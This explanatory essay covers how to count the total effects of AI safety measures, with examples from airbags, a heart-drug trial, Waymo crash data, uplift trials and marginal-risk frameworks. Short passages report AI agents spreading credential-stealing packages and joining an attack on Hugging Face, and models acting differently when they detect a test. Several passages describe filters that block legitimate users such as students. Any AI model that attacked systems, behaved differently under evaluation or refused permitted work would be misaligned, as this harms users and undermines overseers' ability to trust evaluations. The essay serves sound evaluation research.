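# Counting the total effects of AI safety interventions, including their side effects

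## Target effects and total effects

A safety intervention is any measure to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a filter, a training method, a release restriction, a law or a research programme. Its makers usually judge it by its effect on the one harm they had in mind. For example, a company might add a filter to its chatbot to stop questions about making dangerous pathogens. The filter turns away some people who want to hurt others, but it also turns away a nursing student revising for an exam on anthrax and a pharmacist who then spends twenty minutes finding what the chatbot would have told her in one. If the company reports only the dangerous requests it stopped, it leaves out the filter's effects on the student and the pharmacist.

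The harm that the company set out to reduce, here a biological attack, is the *target risk*. Any other change that the filter causes is a *side effect*, good or bad. A *countervailing risk* is a bad side effect of a particular sort: a new or increased risk that comes from the measure against the target risk. The *baseline* is the level of harm and benefit that one would expect without the filter. The *total effect* is the sum of all the changes the filter causes, measured against that baseline:

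$$\text{total effect} = \sum_i w_i \left( Y_i^{\text{with}} - Y_i^{\text{without}} \right)$$

Here *i* indexes the outcomes, such as attacks, abandoned coursework and lost working time. *Y* is the level of an outcome with or without the intervention, and *w* is its weight, or how much one unit of it matters. Harms have negative weights, so a fall in harm raises the total.

Anyone who uses the formula has to list the outcomes, estimate the difference for each, and choose the weights. Some invented numbers show how each job can go wrong. Suppose that 100 fraudsters a month ask a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank, and a new filter refuses 90 of them. Of those 90, 70 get their letter from another system. Without the filter there would be 100 letters; with it there are 10 + 70 = 80. The difference is 20 letters, although the company's log shows 90 refusals. Now suppose that the filter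 also makes 300 honest customers a month give up on a complaint to their bank. Someone who never lists that outcome will call the filter a success. Someone who does list it still has to decide how bad a fraudulent letter is, and the filter comes out ahead only if one letter is worse than 15 abandoned complaints. (How to choose such weights is a hard problem of its own.)

Car airbags give a real example. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites figures from the US road safety regulator showing that since the 1980s driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. If every death counts equally, the net gains are 1,481 and 132 lives. The passenger-side gain is more sensitive to this assumption, because it would fall to zero if each child's death counted as much as about five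 of the lives saved.

The two halves of that sum also rest on different kinds of evidence. Investigators can trace the 32 children, but nobody can identify the 164 survivors, because their number is an estimate of what would have happened in cars without airbags. It is likewise easier to identify a pharmacist who was refused help than an attack that never took place. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996) reports a related, long-standing complaint from environmentalists about cost-benefit analysis, that the benefits of regulation are nearly always less certain and harder to quantify than its costs. A count that includes only what is easy to measure will therefore tend to be biased against the intervention.

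### Where countervailing risks fall

The idea of counting total effects is older than AI safety, and much of the vocabulary comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy by Graham and Wiener. They sort countervailing risks by whether the new harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four classes, which Esty sets out in his review of the book. The AI cases in the table are made up for illustration.

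| Class | Kind of harm | People harmed | An AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | To prevent overdoses, a chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses. A user guesses the dose and overdoses. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | An age check keeps teenagers away from sexual content. It also collects their identity documents, and thieves steal them. |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A company blocks scam letters in English. The fraudsters turn to victims whose language the filter handles badly. |
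| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Workers read and label plans for violent attacks so that a filter can learn to block them. The public is safer, and some of the workers suffer lasting distress. |

One measure can produce several classes of effect at once. In the book's chapter on American fuel-economy rules, as Esty summarises it, efficient cars were cheaper to run, so people drove more, and new cars cost more, so people kept less efficient old ones for longer. Both responses reduced the fuel savings, so they count as offsets. The rules also led manufacturers to build smaller cars, in which more people died in crashes, and that is a different kind of harm. Eating fish also has a side effect, because it exposes people to traces of carcinogens, but the book's chapter on fish concludes that the added cancer risk is minute compared with the protection against heart disease.

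The classes are most useful for showing where to look for side effects. Transfers and transformations are easy to miss because they fall on people other than those the measure was meant to help. Graham and Wiener call such people an "omitted voice", and Esty is convinced by their explanation that regulators can easily disregard an effect that is spread thinly over a diffuse group or lies outside their mandate. A team responsible for preventing misuse of a chatbot is in much the same position, since nobody has asked it to record what happens to the labellers.

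Wiener lists about ten possible cases of countervailing risk, from asbestos removal to police chases. He says the list shows how widespread the problem is, but he does not vouch for each case. He thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm, though he admits that this is difficult to test because nobody can observe the same country with a different regulatory history. *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008) is more sceptical about how often countervailing risks matter. It reviews a large number of proclaimed tradeoffs and concludes that only a few were real. Sometimes the new risk had never appeared, and in many other cases a safer alternative had been available when the regulators made their decision.

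If regulators passed over a safer alternative, the harm from the measure they chose still belongs in the total effect of what they did, because people still suffered it. But the second finding does undermine the inference that, because a measure has a countervailing risk, it would have been better to do nothing. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) describes how the United States moved children to the rear seat and introduced airbags that adjust to the occupant, which kept the protection for adults and removed much of the danger to children. Wiener calls a change that reduces several risks together a "risk-superior move".

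### Side effects that help

Analysts who have a special term for harmful side effects but none for helpful ones will make lopsided lists of side effects. This is the main objection to risk tradeoff analysis that Rascoff and Revesz raise in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002). They argue that analysts look only for ways in which a rule backfires, and that government reviewers make the bias worse in practice by paying more attention to hidden harms than to hidden benefits. They give good examples of helpful side effects. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, introduced to clean the air, also sharply reduced deaths from carbon monoxide accidents and suicides. Doctors first used aspirin against pain and fever and now also use it to prevent heart attacks.

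Security work at an AI company can have helpful side effects too. Suppose a company restricts access to its servers to prevent theft of its model. If the same controls protect customers' conversations, they also stop thieves and curious employees from reading them. An evaluation based only on model theft would miss this privacy benefit and undervalue the work.

Wiener replies, with page citations, that the analysis recommended in the 1995 book did include co-benefits. He may well be right about the text, but Rascoff and Revesz's claim is about what analysts and reviewers later did, which can't be settled by citing the book. Both sides agree that every important effect should be counted, whether it is a benefit or a harm.

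An analyst who tries to count "every important effect" still has to decide where to stop, because each change causes further changes. Wiener suggests following a further effect when it is large enough, and when knowing about it could improve the decision enough to justify the study and the delay.

Analysts also risk counting the same loss twice. In his earlier article, Wiener separates the injuries a treatment causes from the other uses its money could have had, since a medicine can be harmful or harmless whatever its price. Some analysts convert the cost of a rule into lives lost by estimating how much shorter people live when they are poorer. That is a legitimate way to express a cost, but an analyst who enters the money and the lost lives as separate outcomes double-counts the loss.

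### Evaluation without knowing the aim

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who wrote about how to evaluate schools and social programmes, proposed goal-free evaluation in the early 1970s. In this method, the evaluator deliberately avoids learning what a programme's designers wanted to achieve. She finds out what the programme did to people and compares that with what they needed. Scriven worried that evaluators who know the aim look for signs of it and call everything else a "side effect", which makes it sound minor before anyone has measured it.

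To apply the method to the pathogen filter, the company would give an evaluator the chatbot's logs from before and after the change, let her interview users, and withhold the memo explaining why it made the change. She would probably hear about the nursing student within a day, but she would probably miss the filter's main benefit, if it has one. Attacks with pathogens are so rare that a year would most likely pass without one whether or not the filter worked, and an evaluator who does not know that attacks were the concern has no reason to estimate their probability. For AI measures against rare catastrophes, goal-free evaluation is therefore useful as a supplement to ordinary evaluation but would be badly misleading as a replacement. An older objection is that somebody has to decide what people need, and if the evaluation sets aside the designers' goals, the evaluator may substitute her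 own without anyone noticing.

### Surrogate outcomes

Even an evaluator who has the right outcome in mind may be unable to measure it, and will then use a *surrogate outcome*, a stand-in that is easier to measure. Medical researchers learned how dangerous surrogate outcomes can be from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

Heart attack survivors who have frequent irregular heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the irregular beats, and it seemed reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths, but nobody knew whether they did. To find out, investigators recruited 2,309 patients and tried three drugs on them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). At least one drug suppressed the irregular beats in 1,727 patients, or 75 percent. Only these patients entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to receive either the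 active drug or a placebo.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The relative risk was 2.5 (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis, as summarized in Journal Watch (1991), found similar results, with 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

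The investigators admitted to the comparison only people whose irregular beats a drug had suppressed, so every patient had already passed the surrogate test. The excess included the harm that the drugs were supposed to prevent. Thirty-three patients on the two drugs died from irregular heartbeats or had a nonfatal cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this was a risk offset large enough to outweigh the benefit. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) points out that the drug companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the problem, and credits the randomised, placebo-controlled design with exposing it.

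AI safety relies heavily on surrogates. Common surrogates include the refusal rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model declines) and the score on a safety benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). A refusal rate of 99 percent describes how a model answers the requests on a list. A refusal prevents harm only if the person asking meant harm, could not get the same help elsewhere, and was capable of acting on it, but the refusal rate measures none of these conditions.

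The comparison with CAST is weaker for rare harms. Cardiologists could count deaths, and following patients for an average of ten months gave them an answer. Developers who worry about a pandemic have no cases to measure against, so they may have to rely on a surrogate. For more frequent harms such as fraud, they should be able to check whether better scores are associated with fewer victims.

In several recent papers, researchers ask evaluators to look past a system's immediate output. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) sort the effects of AI by order. First-order effects are what a system puts out, second-order effects are the longer-term consequences of people using it, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. They argue that benchmarks measure only first-order effects, because most benchmarks for generative AI use single questions and answers,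 which cannot show how people interpret an answer or what they do with it. They propose field tests of ordinary use, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and programme evaluation as practised in Scriven's field. *Reality Check* is a position paper about AI in general. They argue in it for measuring second-order effects but do not measure those of any safety intervention.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) addresses a narrower subject, how the components of one AI product affect each other. Its hypothetical example is a workplace mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. One component retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a second, from an outside supplier, wrongly classifies them as signs of a mental health crisis. A language model then receives a crisis plan and writes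 a therapeutic reply, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file for ordinary stress. Crisis detection is a safety measure, but here it creates a countervailing risk for the person it was supposed to protect. An auditor who tested only the language model would find a sensible reply to a crisis, because the mistake happened before the model received anything.

Neumann and Singh attribute much of the difficulty to divided control, because each company in the chain sees and manages only its own components. Hospitals offer some evidence that this matters. Wiener cites a study of more than 30,000 patient records in New York State, which found that the care itself caused an injury in 3.7 percent of hospital stays. Of those injuries, 72.3 percent were not due to physician error. He mainly blames fragmented care, above all poor sharing of information between the parts of a hospital.

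## Establishing how much harm AI would cause without the intervention

Researchers could estimate the rate of medical injuries in New York's hospitals because their sample of records included stays in which nothing went wrong. Nobody outside the AI companies has such a sample for chatbots. Newspapers may report a case in which a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, but the conversations that ended well stay on the company's servers. To set a baseline, an analyst has to find out how much harm happens now, then estimate how much would happen anyway, because the people involved could have used a search engine, a textbook or another company's model.

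### Incident counts have no denominator

Most public figures on AI harm come from two collections of news stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from the public and merges all reports about one event into a single entry. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed the whole database, which then held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other collection. Its software processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In April 2026 the OECD listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could have led to harm.

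Both collections count press reports but not how often AI is used. In Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, an adviser to a project that classifies AI incidents calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

An invented example shows why it matters. A database records 100 chatbot incidents in one year and 180 in the next, a rise of 80 percent. Meanwhile the number of users grows from 500 million to 1.2 billion, so the rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 incidents per million users. The average user is a quarter safer, provided that the share of harmful events reaching the database has stayed the same. (Total harm has still gone up, and a government that pays for hospitals may care more about the total.)

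But the share of harmful events that reach the database has probably changed. Suppose the first year's 100 reports came from 1,000 harmful events, so 10 percent were reported and the true rate was 2 per million users. If detection improved and 15 percent were reported in the second year, that year's 180 reports came from 1,200 events, or 1 per million users, and the rate halved. If journalists lost interest and only 5 percent were reported, the same 180 reports came from 3,600 events, or 3 per million users, and the rate rose by half.

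Small changes in detection can greatly change the number of recorded cases, because each case has to pass several filters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists five: someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise it as a failure of AI, make a record that survives, and pass that record on, and the database has to include it. The biases at each stage multiply. If half of all cases pass each filter, about 3 percent reach the database. If 60 percent pass each one, almost 8 percent do, so the count is two and a half times as high with no change in the harm.

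Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable for safety measures, because some of these measures increase how many incidents get reported. A company that adds a button for reporting bad conversations will record more incidents the following year, and an evaluator who looks only at the totals would wrongly conclude that the button was harmful.

It is currently hard to tell which way incident counts are biased. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares an index of incidents with AI usage to help insurers, lists the same bias. However, it suggests that a much stronger effect works in the opposite direction, because individual failures stop being news as AI becomes routine. The index also includes figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, which rise when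 the companies invest more in detection, and legal filings, which depend on lawyers' interest in AI as well as on harm.

The OECD partly makes up for the missing denominator by dividing incidents by all AI-related events in the news. Its website reported a fall in this ratio, while *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference talk on the OECD's data, reported that the ratio was stable and the number of incidents was rising. Neither result measures the danger to a user. If newspapers doubled their coverage of AI by adding stories about share prices, the ratio would halve without any change in how dangerous chatbots are.

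Some kinds of harm hardly appear in these collections. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone would report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. It draws its sample of companies from filings with the American securities regulator. Only one company in the sample, Alphabet, has more linked incidents than OpenAI, which was outside it. Without usage figures, we can't tell whether OpenAI's products are more dangerous than others or just more widely used.

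The companies could fill many of these gaps, but they have a reason not to, since a written record of harm helps anyone who wants to sue, as a note from the AI Incident Database points out. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. The outcome could affect roughly two thousand similar lawsuits.

Official incident counts will be of limited help in estimating AI harm because they will include only the incidents that reporting laws cover. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but that the Act's definition of harm to property appears to cover only physical objects. The European Commission interprets the duty as including serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation does not bind the courts. In May 2026,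 OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident. California's law has a similar gap, since it requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model only if the theft causes death or injury.

### Distress among users is not harm from the product

Even when a company publishes a rate with a proper denominator, the rate may measure something other than harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

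People think about suicide whether or not they use a computer, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it because it is available in the middle of the night. Similarly, a hospital's patients are sicker than the people walking past it, but that doesn't mean the hospital made them ill. The 1.2 million figure therefore shouldn't be read as the number of people ChatGPT has harmed.

The harm depends on how the conversations affected these users. If a chatbot pushed one in a thousand of them towards an attempt they would not otherwise have made, that would be 1,200 people a week, a catastrophe. If it also persuaded two in a thousand to call someone who kept them safe, it would on balance be preventing attempts. The figure of 0.15 percent is compatible with both of these possibilities and many others. The estimate does show how many people a change to the product could help or harm, which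 is a good reason to study the change carefully.

Even as a measure of distress, the figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. For instance, if the true prevalence were 0.05 percent, a classifier that caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would produce a reported figure of 0.15 percent.

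### Self-driving taxis against human drivers

Self-driving taxis have the strongest baseline of any AI product, because human drivers do the same job on the same streets and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its crashes and miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

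Waymo's researchers estimate the crash rate of human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because dense districts have more crashes, the researchers give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars spend the most time.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because counting crashes would badly distort the result. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo counts crashes per mile for its own cars, so the comparable human figure is one crash per 100 miles.

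Finally, the researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This makes human drivers look worse, but without the correction the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 percent. The researchers make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

The main result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison made when Waymo had driven only 7.1 million miles, which already showed an 80 percent reduction in injury crashes.

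In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published an outside check on Waymo's study of its own cars. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how researchers took the crash reports that all self-driving companies had filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that test. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

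IIHS could do this only for Waymo, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo's competitors don't disclose their mileage. The industry's association has recommended a national data repository, but the legislation has stalled, according to *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026).

Several researchers remain unconvinced, and Zipper (2026) collects their objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, and that comparing this with ordinary human driving is unfair. The benchmark excludes freeways, so this is not a serious flaw in the comparison, but it is still a reason not to assume that the cars would do as well on faster roads.

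Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University observes that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven with no passenger, so there are fewer people in the car to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82 percent. This is a good reply about crashes, but empty seats might still explain some of the larger reduction in serious injuries.

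Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after a major software update, because a safe record under one version is weak evidence that the next is safe. This objection applies more strongly to chatbots, which developers replace several times a year.

When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that this rate is worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, but he, Koopman and Waymo all agree that there is far too little data on deaths to draw a conclusion. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

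If robotaxis are pleasant enough that people travel more, or take one instead of the bus, crashes per mile can fall while crashes per inhabitant rise. Waymo miscalculates when it answers that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before its service caused a net increase in crashes. At an 82 percent reduction in crashes per mile, each human-driven mile that Waymo replaces prevents 0.82 of a human mile's crash risk, and each extra mile adds 0.18. The service would therefore do net harm if it added more than about four and a half new miles for every mile it replaced. That threshold is hard to reach if most riders would otherwise have driven or taken a human taxi, but easy to reach if most would have taken the train.

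So even in this unusually clean case, the answer depends on what people would have done otherwise and on which human drivers the analyst picks for comparison. Waymo uses the average driver, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to know its effect on the status quo. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo reduced bodily injury claims by 92 percent compared with all vehicles and by 90 percent compared with the newest ones.

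### What people could already do

For deliberate misuse, this comparison is usually called *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) so that anyone can download, run and alter them. The table is based on the paper's two worked examples.

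| Step | Finding flaws in software | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who poses it | Hackers and states look for flaws to exploit. | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and celebrities. |
| 2. Estimate the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this. | Photoshop and face-swapping tools existed. A single Telegram bot made over 100,000 images. |
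| 3. List the existing defences | Defenders run the same tools first and pay outsiders to report flaws. | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on home computers. |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attack that used an open model this way. | Users adapt models to depict a chosen person, and there are documented victims. |
| 5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Defenders can use the models too and have better access to their own systems. | Nobody can recall the models. Platforms can still remove images and specially adapted models. |
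| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep their advantage and invest in it. | Models already in circulation will stay there, whatever safeguards later ones have. |
| Conclusion in 2024 | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk |

The two examples use the same technology, but the framework gives different results for them, mostly because of steps 3 and 5. Its main attraction is that it turns the dispute over whether open models are dangerous into narrower questions that evidence could answer. Kapoor and colleagues also applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They added that these studies might be right but did not, on their own, demonstrate any added risk.

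The conclusion about software dates from early 2024 and is too old to rely on now. LawAI recounts that in July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack that compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents did not run on open models, but an assessment that relied on there being no known attacks in 2024 would need redoing.

Other researchers try to quantify this comparison. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes attack scenarios, such as ransomware against a medium-sized firm, and estimates each risk factor twice, for a world with no significant use of AI and for one in which all the attackers use it fully. To illustrate with invented numbers, 1,000 attempted attacks a year with a 2 percent success rate and a loss of $50,000 per successful attack give a baseline loss of $1 million.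 If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the loss becomes $2.25 million, so the marginal risk is $1.25 million. Because the method multiplies the factors together, errors in the individual estimates can compound.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and expert judgement to estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI. It notes that the method works differently for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. There is no history of that happening without AI, so the baseline is zero and all of the risk is marginal (added by AI).

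### A trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Expert estimates of added risk depend on the experts' judgment. An *uplift trial* instead measures the effect directly, by comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory.

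Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks, or 39 four-hour sessions, to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

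Only 4 of the 77 people with a language model (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without one (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped, because the trial had only nine successes in total and so had little power to detect an effect. The researchers had assumed success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent in their power calculation. The language-model group also tended to do better on other measures. In cell culture, the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 percent of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the language-model group completed the step.

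Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pooled tasks and estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 of 100 novices would succeed without a language model, the best guess is that 14 would succeed with one, and the data are compatible with anything from 7 to 26. The researchers planned this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than one they had committed to in advance. Still, it is the more useful of the two findings for setting a baseline, because it gives a plausible upper limit.

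That upper limit applies to beginners using the models of mid-2025. In the transcripts, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but in the DNA assembly task the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Better models may not make those mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised systems that make fewer of them. Users may also get better at using the models. Forty percent of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although beginners need help with problems that a photograph can show, such as a failing cell culture.

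Other obstacles may change more slowly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper came out the following February, so developers had released newer models before the results were published. Any trial this long will have the same problem as long as models keep improving this quickly.

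### Testing with and without the safeguards

The language models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. So the trial estimates what novices could do if that protection failed or did not exist. It does not measure how much the filters would have reduced any help the models gave.

To calculate the total effect of a model's safeguards, a developer needs to test the model both with and without them. Suppose two models each answer 8 of 100 dangerous questions with their safeguards on. Without safeguards, the first answers 10 and the second answers 80. The first model's safeguards therefore stop 2 answers and the second's stop 72, and the second model is far more dangerous if somebody finds a way round them. A developer who tested only the finished products would miss these differences and rate the models as equally safe.

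Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most companies published test results for their models either with safeguards or without them, but not both. They illustrated the problem with four models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry, answering 70 to 75 percent of test questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15 percent, but they knew less chemistry. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so as a substitute they tested knowledge with questions mild enough to get past the filters. They present this as a demonstration of the method, not a safety assessment.

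The test without safeguards matters more for open models, because users can retrain the model and remove its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that frontier models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so a model may behave better in any kind of test than it will afterwards.

### When each company measures from the last release

Marginal risk is measured against the tools people already have, which now include other companies' models, so the baseline can rise with each release. For example, 5 in 100 novices might be able to complete a dangerous procedure with a search engine. One company releases a model that raises the number to 7 and reports an increase of 2. A rival compares its model with that one, finds that 9 novices succeed, and also reports an increase of 2. After ten such releases, 25 in 100 novices can complete the procedure, five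 times as many as at the start, even though each company accurately reported an increase of only 2.

Simultaneous releases make the problem worse. If two companies publish equally capable models on the same day, removing either one changes nothing, because people can use the other. Each company can then say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the two models together may have raised the risk a great deal.

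One remedy is to fix the baseline at a date. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did this for biological and chemical weapons. A model reached the "High" level if it gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Under that rule, the ten small steps would add up. The framework also contained a moving baseline, because it allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

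These conditions are better than none, but the last one sets a floor that drops whenever the least careful company lowers its standards. Anthropic reasoned similarly in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that if a competitor had already created the danger, Anthropic would add little to it.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also uses a moving baseline. It reserves the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, so an open model of a given ability will face lighter checks each year as closed models improve. The comparison also overlooks that a company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter to it after release, but nobody can recall an open one. An open model that adds no risk at release may therefore add a lot later, if the closed models it was compared with become better protected. The framework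 acknowledges that a comparison at release is not enough and proposes explicit triggers for repeating it.

### Whether marginal risk is the right standard

The best argument for using marginal risk is that it follows from the idea of a total effect. A filter that hides what any encyclopedia prints prevents no harm, and it still stops a nursing student from using the AI to revise. Someone who counts dangerous answers without asking where else people could get them will recommend many such filters. Estimating marginal risk also shows where effort would do more good. With faked sexual images, for example, it makes sense to act against the images because recalling the models isn't feasible.

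Critics can accept all of this and still worry about the burden of proof. Hong and colleagues needed 153 people and eight weeks to get an estimate that ranges from a modest reduction to more than a doubling, and most misuse risks have had no trial at all. With so little evidence, developers would release nearly every model if they restricted only those with a demonstrated marginal risk, and almost none if they released only those shown to have no marginal risk. The idea of marginal risk does not favour either rule, but people often write as though a lack of evidence for marginal risk were evidence that the risk is low.

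Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of yet, and that it has no way of weighing the marginal risk of a release against the marginal benefits.

Asking who is making the decision partly solves the problem of moving baselines. A company considering a filter for its own chatbot cannot change what its rivals sell, so it is right to treat their models as part of the baseline (how many users would switch is a separate question). A legislature can change what every company sells, so it should compare a world where every model has the filter with one where none does. The two comparisons can give very different results. If would-be attackers can always move to another chatbot, each company may correctly estimate that its own filter prevents nothing. An official who added up those estimates would wrongly conclude that a law requiring the filter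 everywhere would also prevent nothing.

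## Study designs that can detect side effects

Companies and legislatures need to know what happens to people without the filter. Study designs differ mainly in how they find those people.

### Randomised holdouts

In a randomised holdout, a company introduces a safeguard but withholds it from a randomly chosen group of users. The two groups then differ only by chance and by the safeguard, so if the gap between them is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the safeguard caused it. This is true of every outcome the company records, including ones it never expected the safeguard to affect, which makes the design especially good for finding side effects. For example, an analyst can test whether a fraud filter changed the number of cancelled subscriptions without a theory of how it might do so.

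An evaluator who randomizes by account has to assume that treating one account doesn't affect the others, which is often false for chatbots. Suppose fraudsters get 200 letters a month from a chatbot, and the company puts a filter on a random half of all accounts. The filter refuses 40 of the 100 requests in its half, and those 40 fraudsters try again from a second account that has no filter. The company counts 60 letters in the filtered half and 140 in the other, and concludes that the filter cuts fraud by 57 percent, although fraudsters still get 200 letters. The 57 percent figure is also the wrong forecast for a full release, which would cut the letters by 40 percent because the refused fraudsters would have no unfiltered account to use.

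Randomising whole schools, firms or towns reduces this problem, because people mostly influence others in their own group. But it requires a larger study, because members of a group resemble one another and so each extra member adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' outcomes. With schools of 1,000 pupils and a correlation of only 0.01, the study needs about 11 times as many pupils as it would if they were randomised individually.

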